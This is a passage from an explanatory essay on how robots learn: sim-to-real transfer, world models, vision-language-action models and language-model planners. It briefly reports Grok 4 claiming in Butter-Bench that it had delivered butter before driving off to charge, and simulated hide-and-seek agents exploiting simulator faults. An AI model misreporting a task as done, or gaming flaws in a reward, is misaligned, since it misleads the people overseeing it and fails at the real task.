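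A model that has already learned from text and images may also need less robot data. Hausman says his company starts from such models because a robot would otherwise have to experience everything in the world for itself to acquire common sense. A single task can need very little data. Zhao and colleagues reported that ALOHA learned to do tasks such as slotting in a battery autonomously, with 80% to 90% success, from about ten minutes of demonstrations each. The tests used the same tasks in much the same setting as the demonstrations. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023), who describe another cheap remote-control system in *GELLO*, say that the quality, scale and variety of demonstrations are what limit learned policies.

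The gap is partly one of learning methods. LeCun's four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the fleet of 1,000 robots would gather that many hours of data in less than a day. Yet no robot trained on a day of such a fleet's data can dress itself, as many four-year-olds can. The child has advantages that the robots lack, including an evolved brain, skin that can feel, and the freedom to choose what to try next. If engineers could supply some of these, the amount of data in Goldberg's estimate would no longer be a sensible target.

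A reader of Paxton's post objected that picking up a cup is a different movement for each kind of hand, whereas a word is the same for every language model. If experience transfers poorly between robots, each new design will need much of its data collected again, and better hardware will make old data less useful.

Goldberg's own answer is to put robots to work early and let the work pay for the data. He would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough for a narrow job, then use the data from that job to teach them related ones. This is how Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Hausman expects the same process to make the cost of data "basically negative", because customers will pay for the work that produces it.

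Deployed robots also don't need a person to steer every movement. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine says that once his company's model was competent enough, it could improve from spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup". He also says a robot folding a T-shirt can usually see its mistake, correct it and learn from the correction. His median estimate for when robots could run a household alone was about 2030.

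Paxton notes that more than four million industrial arms were operating in factories in 2023, but that they produce very little useful data because they repeat the same movements. To produce useful data, a robot needs varied work in which mistakes do little harm. Hausman says that tasks where failure could be catastrophic are not the place to start. Data from working robots will accumulate first for parcels and laundry, and last for jobs such as lifting a patient out of bed, where the robot's sense of force matters most and a remote operator is least able to supply it.

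## Can a simulated body replace a physical one?

A simulated robot needs no operator and can't damage itself or its surroundings. If a virtual body is enough to learn through, the embodied-first route can proceed without better batteries, skin or gearboxes. A simulated robot also gathers experience much faster than a physical one. According to Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?*, the AI controlling MIT's cheetah robot got 100 days of running practice in three hours of simulation, 800 times faster than real time. At that speed, a single setup would need just over a year to match the 7.3 million hours that 1,000 remote-controlled robots could record in a year.

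Researchers disagree about whether a virtual body counts as a body. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021), Roy, Posner and colleagues note this debate and define embodied intelligence as a purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment. They accept a simulated environment if it enforces physical constraints. Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, told Freethink that AI systems without a physical body "can never be truly intelligent". Meta nevertheless trains agents in a simulator, AI Habitat, which began in 2019 with scans of real homes and added simulated people in 2023.

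Most of the evidence concerns whether skills learned in a simulator work on a real robot, and much less concerns whether practice in a simulator makes a system better at thinking.

### How a robot learns to walk in 15 minutes

Using on a physical robot a policy learned in simulation is called sim-to-real transfer, and it works best for walking. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, using one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. The process has five steps:

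1. Engineers give a physics simulator the shape, mass and joint limits of the robot's parts. The simulator then repeatedly calculates how the body moves in response to its motors, gravity and the ground.
2. The graphics card runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy receives a command to move at a certain speed and gets a new one every 10 seconds. One command in five is to stand still.
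3. A reinforcement learning program rewards the policy for matching the command and staying upright, and penalises it for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. An attempt lasts at most 20 seconds and ends early if the robot falls. The program adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more reward.
4. The engineers vary the simulation at random. They change the robot's mass, its friction with the ground, the response of its motors and the delay before a command takes effect. They also add rough ground and push the robot every few seconds.
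5. They copy the finished policy onto the real robot.

The random variation, called domain randomisation, is what makes the last step possible. If $\xi$ is one combination of mass, friction, delay and so on, and $p$ is the range from which the simulator draws them, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward $R$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

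No single simulated robot has to be accurate, so long as the real one falls somewhere within the range.

Training a policy across a wide range of simulated conditions, though, makes it cautious. Friction limits how hard a robot can speed up or brake to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0 and the policy can't tell the actual value, it has to stay below 2.9 metres per second squared to be sure of not slipping, even on a floor where $\mu$ is 0.8 and it could reach 7.8. Engineers can recover some of the lost acceleration by giving the policy a memory of its last few movements, from which it can estimate how slippery the floor is.

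Seo and colleagues ran the resulting policies on the real robots. With four larger graphics cards, they also trained the G1 to copy human movements, including a dance more than two minutes long. Their training curves come from the simulator, and their pictures and videos of the real robots don't show how often a robot falls. Other groups use much the same method. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid trained in 4,096 parallel simulations, then walked on the hardware without further training. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) cites stair climbing, jumping and parkour as evidence that learned walking "has matured significantly".

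The method still needs some real hardware. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find and correct the simulator's errors, and train again. Each training run takes 15 minutes, so they can repeat the cycle many times a day, and they need only one or two robots to do it.

### Why hands transfer less well than legs

A walking robot touches the world mainly through its feet, where the forces are large, so small errors in simulated contact matter less than they do for a hand. Suppose a rubber surface pushes back with 5 newtons for every millimetre it is compressed, and the simulator is wrong by 0.4 millimetres about where contact begins. The force is then off by 2 newtons. That hardly matters for a 35-kilogram humanoid, whose feet carry about 340 newtons, but it is enough to make a hand drop a dry glass that needs a grip of about 2.5 newtons.

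Hands also make and break many small contacts at once, and each can stick or slide. Soft materials are even harder to simulate, because cloth can fold in endless ways and a simulator has to handle all of them. Boyuan Chen, who built the self-modelling arm at Columbia and now runs a robotics laboratory at Duke University, told Freethink that simulators can't model even a bouncing ball very well. A walking robot can correct a bad step with the next one, but a robot that drops a cup usually can't continue its task.

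OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, from 2019, was the first famous attempt to get round these problems. The team couldn't accurately measure the friction and elasticity of the cube or the hand, so it varied them in simulation. Training began with a single version of the simulation, and a program widened the ranges whenever the policy did well enough. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the turns. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% on cubes that needed 26. If every turn was equally likely to fail, it got each one right about 94% to 97% of the time.

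Researchers have since narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares ordinary randomisation, the automatic kind that OpenAI introduced, and a newer version in which a large pretrained model guides what to vary. The success rates in simulation and on the real hand were:

| Method | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | Turning an object in the hand, simulated | Turning an object in the hand, real |
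|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Automatic randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% | 63.8% | 42.5% |
| Guided by a pretrained model | 96.8% | 92.3% | 81.4% | 71.2% |

With the newest method, the gap is under 5 points for picking up and putting down an object, but still about 10 for turning one within the hand. The method averaged 78.2% over six real tasks, 13 points better than the best competing method, which had learned from real demonstrations. The Zhejiang University hand, which also practised in simulation, reached 85% on its own five tasks. These are among the best results of 2026, but the tasks differ too much to say which is better.

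Simple grasping transfers well from simulation to reality. In *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026), three different robot hands grasped ten everyday objects in five positions each, with success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%. Longer sequences of contact are much harder. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the best policy for repeatedly reorienting a cube with a real hand averaged 2.0 reorientations in a row over ten trials. Performance dropped a lot from simulation to reality, even though the researchers had measured the hardware carefully and randomised the simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that a better approximation of contact let a force-sensitive hand work without retraining.

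A low score on a real robot does not always come from an inaccurate simulator. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five policies only on simulated data, then tested them on a real arm that had to place, pour and hang things. The best policy succeeded 25% of the time, with 40% for putting a banana on a plate and 10% for hanging a mug. The strongest and weakest policies and tasks were the same in simulation. The robots mostly failed at things they had never learned properly, which more accurate physics would not have fixed.

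### Game worlds and generated worlds

Engineers build physics simulators for particular robots and tasks, but two lines of work at Google DeepMind aim for much more variety. One is SIMA, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the company says that Gemini, its family of language models, has helped turn SIMA from an agent that follows instructions into a companion that plays alongside people.

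An agent can learn to explore, find things and plan in a game world, but it learns very little about using a hand, because pressing a key to pick up an axe gives no practice in gripping one.

Genie is DeepMind's line of models that generate a world while somebody moves around in it. A game's designers program what happens when a ball hits a wall, but Genie has learned from data what usually happens and generates the images accordingly. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the latest version in *Genie 4* (October 2026), with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. DeepMind's announcement called simulating the world "a crucial aspect of building AGI", according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

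DeepMind has begun connecting Genie to robots. Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that a robot's actions could be rehearsed before anyone tried them physically. As described, the experiment did not go on to test the actions on a physical robot. Free Press Journal also reports, citing Wikipedia, that the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. Driving suits a generated world because a car normally touches only the road.

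Genie 4 has three limits as a training ground for hands:

- A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. That is plenty for walking, where Seo and colleagues' attempts last 20 seconds, but too short for cooking a meal, and details can drift in longer scenes.
- It runs in real time, so each copy provides only an hour of experience per hour, while a physics simulator can run far faster.
- It produces images and sound but not forces, so a robot hand in a Genie world would see a cup without feeling it.

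Better computers will probably help with the first two. The third would need recordings of touch, which hardly exist.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun wants systems to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained at the RAISE conference in July 2026 why he had left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. A world model, in his sense, predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. In a lecture in Paris that September, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

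In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a set of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the numbers for parts of the video it wasn't given. It predicts these numbers rather than pixels because nobody can predict exactly how a curtain will ripple, and a robot reaching past the curtain doesn't need that detail.

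In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta tested the idea on real robot arms. They trained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it learned how the arm's movements change the scene. To make the arm do something, they showed the system a picture of the desired result. The system encoded the current view as $z$ and the picture as $z_{goal}$, and looked for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ whose predicted result was closest to the picture:

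$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \left\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, z) - z_{goal} \right\rVert_1$$

It did this by trying 800 random candidates, keeping the best, trying more like them and repeating this ten times. The arm carried out the first action, and the search began again.

The arms were the same type as those in the recordings, but in two laboratories that the recordings didn't cover. They reached a target position every time. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. Given two extra pictures showing the stages in between, they picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a rival model retrained on the same recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts at those last two tasks. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, compared with 4 minutes for a model that generated video. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding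 one that worked.

This supports LeCun, since the system learned to control an arm with only one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of internet video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites work that attributes the success to the combination of predicting summaries instead of pixels and including the robot's actions. Video alone would not have been enough, because the system has to learn what its own arm does.

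Meta has continued the work without him. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of predictors on about 15,000 hours of robot video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, working from a single picture of the finished task, the largest predictor grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. They also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes written instructions, which scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same three tasks. They suspect it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, and they warn against comparing the two models directly.

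The world models gained abilities in a regular order as training compute increased. In simulation, they could move the hand to a position after about $10^{20}$ operations and hold on to an object while moving after about $3 \times 10^{20}$. They learned to go around an obstacle between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$. Pushing an object to a target took about $10^{22}$, a hundred times as much as moving the hand, so contact is hard for world models as well as for physics simulators.

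Zholus and colleagues also found that the prediction error $L$ depends on the computing $C$ used in training as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. With their values for real-robot data, $E$ is 0.218, and the other term shrinks to roughly 0.005 for the largest training run. Ten times as much computing could therefore reduce the error by only two or three per cent. They conclude that the models are close to saturation on present data and training methods. The floor can move, however. When they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, it fell.

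LeCun has since worked on another weakness of JEPA models, which is that they predict the average of the possible outcomes, and this average can be wrong in every particular case. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a remedy that he, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku propose, using the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The boat steers left and lands two metres further downstream than the model predicted. The system then estimates where the boat would have landed after steering right by adding the same two metres to the model's prediction for that direction. This answers one of Pearl's questions about what would have happened otherwise.

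The shortcut works over short steps because the effects of steering and current each grow in proportion to time $t$, while any interaction between them grows with $t^2$. It relies on the world changing smoothly, but contact often isn't smooth. A finger either touches a cup or doesn't, and a held object can suddenly slip. The method is therefore likely to help least with the tasks that are hardest for robots.

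### Learning what nobody put into the simulator

The usual objection to virtual bodies is that a simulator contains only what its makers programmed or what was in its training data. Roy and colleagues argue that the physical world is a richer source of information than any dataset or "even most simulated worlds". Chen adds that people can't write down the rules of social life, so simulated people will behave with less variety than real ones. More training can make matters worse, because an agent rewarded in a faulty simulator will find the faults. When OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in 2019, some learned to ride on top of boxes in a way the real world would not allow.

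Defenders of simulation can reply that a learner may discover things its makers didn't know. The rules of chess fit on a page, but programs that practise against themselves have found strategies that surprised grandmasters. The sprinting humanoid's raised hands are a physical example. The posture followed from the physics its engineers had put into the simulator, but none of them had planned it.

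This reply works only for consequences of what the simulator includes. If a simulator doesn't model how rubber wears, no amount of practice in it will teach a robot that its fingertips are getting slippery. Engineers can add the missing part once they know about it, but they usually learn about it from a real machine. Learned simulators may need fewer such additions, since video contains many things that nobody thought to program. But according to *Physical AI*, human video doesn't record a robot's joints, its gripper signals, touch, or what happens when a robot carries out an action. The monograph also describes PlayWorld, in which robots play with objects unsupervised to record slips and near-collisions for training a world model. That would fill some of the gap, but it requires real robots.

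How much the objection matters also depends on what the virtual body is for. A robot that has to handle real cups needs a simulator that gets friction right. A system that only has to learn to reason may not, just as a person can learn strategy from chess without real armies. Of the four arguments for embodiment, a virtual body satisfies the one about causes and probably the one about meaning, at least for ideas such as "bigger" and "inside". But like the simulated walker, it saves no computing, and its needs are only as real as its designers make them.

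To test how far a virtual body can replace a physical one in learning physical skills, laboratories could publish success rates in simulation and on the real robot side by side, as *DexSim2Real* did. They could use a fixed set of tasks that includes folding cloth, pouring liquid and repeatedly turning an object in the hand. If the gap closed for those tasks, as it nearly has for picking up and putting down objects, robot makers would need physical machines mainly for testing.

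To test whether a simulated body is enough for general intelligence, researchers could take three copies of the same model and give the first extra practice in virtual worlds, the second the same number of hours on real robots, and the third more text and video. They could then test all three on problems that involve no movement, such as planning, unfamiliar physics questions and working out causes. If virtual practice helped as much as real practice, and both helped more than extra text and video, the embodied-first route could go ahead without waiting for better robots. If only real practice helped, poor hardware would hold that route back.

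## Does what is learned from language carry over to robots?

Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Nvidia all take the combined route to general-purpose robots, starting with a model trained on text and images. This route works only if that training also helps the model control a robot.

According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), language models have a great deal of knowledge and can apply it to new problems, but nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words. The company therefore wants the language model to supply a "theoretical" understanding of physical tasks and robot data to supply a varied base of skills, so that each new task needs only a little extra data. On this view, Moravec's paradox mostly comes from missing data, since machines do badly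 at whatever the web doesn't record.

Physical Intelligence also expects general robot models to beat specialised ones, as happened with language. General language models beat specialised software at its own tasks because they had learned from so much else. The analogy depends on robot recordings becoming as varied as the web, and they are still far from that.

Some supporters of embodiment accept much of this. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that getting from narrow AI to AGI requires interaction with the real world, but in their history of the field they credit language models with making embodied systems more workable. They too name data as the bottleneck.

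### How a vision-language-action model works

A typical example is the model that a University of Pennsylvania laboratory tested in Penn PAL Lab's *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild*. Its training had three stages:

1. A vision-language model with 3 billion adjustable numbers, PaliGemma, learned to produce text about images.
2. Physical Intelligence trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot. Each example pairs camera images and a written instruction with the movements that came next.
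3. The company then fine-tuned it on recordings from one type of arm, the type in the laboratory.

A language model outputs tokens, so the simplest way to get movement out of it is to turn movements into tokens. Google DeepMind's RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps. A movement $a$ between $a_{min}$ and $a_{max}$ becomes the whole number

$$k = \left\lfloor 256\,\frac{a - a_{min}}{a_{max} - a_{min}} \right\rfloor$$

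If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres at a time, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The model writes one number for each direction of movement and rotation, plus one for the gripper, and the robot moves accordingly.

This becomes slow for robots that move quickly. Two arms with 14 motors, updated 50 times a second, would need 700 tokens per second. The Penn laboratory's model uses a compressed code called FAST, which treats each motor's path like a sound wave and keeps only the frequencies that matter. Smooth movements contain few frequencies, so they need far fewer tokens.

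Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, instead generated a continuous path. It starts with random numbers in place of the next 50 movements. A small network $v$ takes in the current path $a_\tau$ and the robot's observations $o$, including the camera images and the instruction, and works out how to shift the numbers towards a sensible movement. It does this in ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

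$$a_{\tau+\delta} = a_\tau + \delta\, v(a_\tau, \tau, o)$$

During training, the network sees recorded movements mixed with noise and learns which way leads back to the recording.

Robot training can also damage what the model learned from the web. Danny Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that a newly added movement network sends poor corrections back into the language model early in training, which makes the robot worse at following instructions. They blocked those corrections and trained the language model on movement tokens instead.

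### From RT-2 to the models of 2026

RT-2, from July 2023, was the first well-known model of this kind. In 2024 Physical Intelligence followed with π0, which it trained on web images and text, public robot recordings and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot. In 2025 Nvidia released GR00T N1, an open model that combines a slower network for processing the scene with a fast one for controlling movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, pairs a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with a vision-language-action model that moves the robot.

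Google DeepMind updated the planner in April 2026. In March 2026, Nvidia previewed GR00T N2, which builds on a model that predicts video and movement together. Such a system's web knowledge comes largely from video, so the combined route can rely less on language than it has so far.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 matched the company's own specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, according to Live in the Future. It also used an unfamiliar air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. Its robot training data included only two loosely related fragments, so it had to rely on what it had learned from the web and other training for the rest. This was a small test, with one appliance and a person giving instructions, but it is the kind of behaviour we would expect if the company is right.

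### What pretraining on text and images adds

In *RT-2*, Anthony Brohan and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of whether knowledge from the web helps robots, with about 6,000 trials on real robots. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier Google model that was not built on a large vision-language model. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often.

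RT-2 was also a much bigger model than RT-1, so the researchers trained a smaller version twice on the same robot data, once starting from a model pretrained on text and images and once from scratch. Physical Intelligence later varied the robot training instead, comparing two models on a set of household tasks. Both were pretrained on text and images, but only one had general robot training.

| Comparison | Without | With |
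|---|---|---|
| Text and image training, small RT-2, unfamiliar conditions | 9% | 42% |
| Large vision-language model (RT-1 against RT-2), familiar tasks | 92% | 91–93% |
| Large vision-language model (RT-1 against RT-2), unfamiliar conditions | 32% | 62% |
| General robot training, Physical Intelligence's household tasks | 0% | 52% |

Web knowledge therefore helped in new surroundings but fell far short when a task required new movements. RT-2 could move a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity, which no robot recording had taught it, but Brohan and colleagues say the web data gave it no new physical skills. The model recombined movements already in its robot data.

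Tests in homes gave similar results. To train its 2025 model π0.5, Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots working in around 100 homes. The model did better in unfamiliar places as the number of training homes grew, and eventually came close to a version trained in the test locations. Leaving web data out of the training reduced performance most when an instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot recordings.

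A robot can also work in unfamiliar homes without any language training, if its job is narrow. Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Utility Models*, trained a separate policy for each of five jobs, such as opening a drawer, on about 1,000 demonstrations from some 40 places. In 2,950 runs, mostly in new surroundings, the policies succeeded on the first try 74% of the time. Success rose to 90% when GPT-4o checked pictures of the result and prompted another try after a failure, though it did not control the robot's movements.

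The Penn laboratory noticed that its robot could still do a task without an instruction. When a scene offers one obvious thing to do, a robot can guess the task from what it sees, so success there is poor evidence that it understood the words. Good tests of language put several possible tasks in the same scene.

### The robot Olympics

The household tasks in the comparison come from Benjie Holson's proposed robot Olympics, published in September 2025. It has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and Holson expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones. Physical Intelligence announced its results that December. It had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

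| Event | Best task achieved | Problem blamed on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | None |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Gold: use a key | None |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up with a dog-waste bag | Gripper can't peel an orange |
| Wet things | Gold: clean a greasy pan | None |

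Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data, but the average success rate was only 52%, and the company did not say how many trials it ran. On average the robots got 72% of the way through a task, compared with 9% for the version without general robot training. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards working in more settings seems to take about ten times as much data.

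The results count against Brooks in one respect. The robots had no force sensors, which Holson had expected them to need for spreading peanut butter and inserting a key. Instead, a wrist camera close to the fingers shows how the rubber and the object deform, and the policy learns to judge force from signs such as a bending knife or squashed bread. Holson says this works far better than he expected, but he considers it an open question whether cameras will be enough for tasks like finding keys in a pocket.

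Hardware stopped the robots at two of the five gold tasks. Hausman's view that better hands won't help much until the software improves fits the other three events, but software can't fix a gripper that is too wide to fit into a sleeve. Both faults are easy to fix. The company planned to fix the gripper in its next version, and the robot could peel the orange with a metal tool, though the company didn't count this because the rules forbid tools. Neither failure involved energy, motors or touch.

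Commercial use has begun on a small scale. A robot running π0.6 folded laundry for a cleaning business and worked without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Holson now estimates that home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. He notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

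### Language models as the robot's planner

A language model can also direct a robot by deciding what to do next and leaving the movement to other software. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only this planning. The task was to help deliver butter in an office with a small wheeled robot that had a camera but no arms, so that no skilled movement was necessary. The model could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on the map or message a person.

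Each model tried each task five times. Three people who had not seen the building did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools. Judging by the scores, each person tried each task once.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where | 0% | 100% |
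| Wait until somebody confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its runs, while people averaged 95%. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and started driving the robot to its charger six seconds later. When planning routes, models picked points in a straight line through walls, and Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% result for route planning to luck. One model tried to drive the robot down the stairs before the researchers explained that the robot had wheels.

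The experiment included Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specially for reasoning about the physical world. It succeeded in 8 of 30 runs (27%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the special training doesn't improve practical intelligence, which would count against the idea that robot experience makes a model think better. The evidence is thin, because the difference could easily be chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also responded about as fast as Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have started from a weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

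The models in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old. In *Claude plays robotics*, published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of bodies, mostly in simulation. Performance depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. When models had to steer a simulated arm movement by movement to do jobs like putting a plate on a stove, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, finished 5.5% of 200 attempts, and several never finished one. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

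Speed alone is a problem, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second and a language model makes one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulated legged robots while the models computed each decision, so the real gap is larger than the scores suggest.

Language models did far better when a vision-language-action model proposed movements that they could accept, change or replace. But on standard tasks, the pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language model overrode good suggestions. The strongest language models helped only on three newly invented tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do at all, and only Mythos Preview solved a good share of them.

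Models trained on text and images could mostly recognise what was in front of them, but they lost track of where they were and which way they faced, which is a failure of body-centred perception. When they steered a simulated robot dog, a depth map laid over the camera image hardly helped, while a compass reading in degrees helped every model. On the arm, a movable cursor that showed what it pointed at and the distance to it raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. On a real robot dog, every model failed to walk one lap of an office corridor using the camera alone.

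Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older models improved, which suggests that they read images badly. The newest models did slightly worse with the descriptions, so the images contained spatial information that the descriptions left out. The average score across the tests also rose with newer models, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. This average excludes tests in which a model steered a walking robot through a ready-made gait.

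Exploration is another weak point, despite the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents built on some of the strongest models of March 2026 failed the hard tasks in BuilderBench, a simulated block-building test. The researchers suspect that the agents explore too little, both physically and in the ideas they consider.

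### Programming a robot dog

Language models help people program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, split at random into two teams and spent a day trying to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the dog's camera and laser scanner, because the web is full of conflicting advice on how to do this. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

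Ten months later the company repeated the software tasks with no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each step (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team. The model still couldn't nudge the ball home, because it corrected its pushes too clumsily when the ball rolled off course.

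The first experiment is only suggestive, since it involved two teams, one day and a toy problem, and Anthropic has an interest in its model doing well. It is still informative about which kinds of work improved. Digital work on the robot, such as finding the right connection, reading sensor data and writing a program, became twenty to forty times faster. Adjusting movement in response to what the robot senses remained out of reach, though a researcher with robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time.

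### Whether AI can design better bodies

Supporters of the language-first route expect digital systems to help design robots, and there are already small examples. *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (2023), by David Matthews and colleagues, describes a program that started with a random block of soft material, simulated it, and added or removed material wherever that would make it move further. After 26 seconds on a laptop, it had a three-legged shape that walked half its own length per second. The researchers then printed a mould and cast the robot in silicone, which took hours. In 2025, Byungchul Kim and colleagues at MIT reported that a generative model had reshaped the legs of a small jumping robot so that it jumped 41% higher than their own design.

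These robots have a few moving parts and one easily measured goal, whereas a hand has dozens of parts, wears out, and has to do jobs with no agreed measure of success. Anthropic notes that designing, building and improving hardware differs from controlling it, and that working in the physical world may be a bottleneck.

A simple formula shows how tight it could be. If design takes up a fraction $f$ of each development cycle and AI makes design $s$ times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by

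$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a new hand takes a year to develop, with four months of design and eight of ordering parts, assembling and testing. Even if design took no time, the cycle would be only 1.5 times faster, because the other eight months would remain. Testing is particularly hard to speed up. A hand that closes every two seconds, day and night, needs about 23 days to reach a million grips and nearly eight months to reach ten million. Testing ten hands at once shows how much they vary, but not what condition any of them will be in after twice as many grips.

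AI could also save time by reducing the number of cycles needed, which the formula leaves out. With a good simulation, Physical Intelligence would have learned that its gripper wouldn't fit into a sleeve before building it. The eight months could also be shortened. Honor's engineers gave their running robot longer legs within four months, and a firm with its own machine shop waits less for parts. A reasonable guess is that digital systems will speed up robot hardware several times over where faults show up in geometry, as all the robot Olympics faults did, or in simulated forces, and much less where they show up only after months of wear.

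### Trials that would settle it

No published experiment varies both kinds of training on one robot with enough trials. A decisive one would train four versions of the same model, with and without text and images and with and without general robot recordings, and run all four in homes that none of them had seen. The number of trials matters, because robots often succeed about half the time and chance is large there. To tell a success rate of $p$ from one that is $d$ higher, each version needs roughly

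$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

trials. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 400 for each version, or 1,600 in all. At two minutes each, that is 53 hours of robot time plus the work of resetting the scenes, which a well-funded laboratory could do in a few weeks. The people scoring the trials shouldn't know which version is running.

The tasks should test recognising objects separately from moving. Some would use familiar movements on unfamiliar objects, and others would need a movement that no recording contains, such as peeling or threading. The evidence so far suggests that text and images will help a lot with unfamiliar objects and hardly at all with new movements. If they did help with new movements, the language-first route would need much less robot data than Goldberg's 100,000 years. Independent tests would make any result easier to believe. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure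 drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter post from early 2026, describes plans with the US standards institute NIST to stage humanoid challenges at a robotics conference in December 2026.

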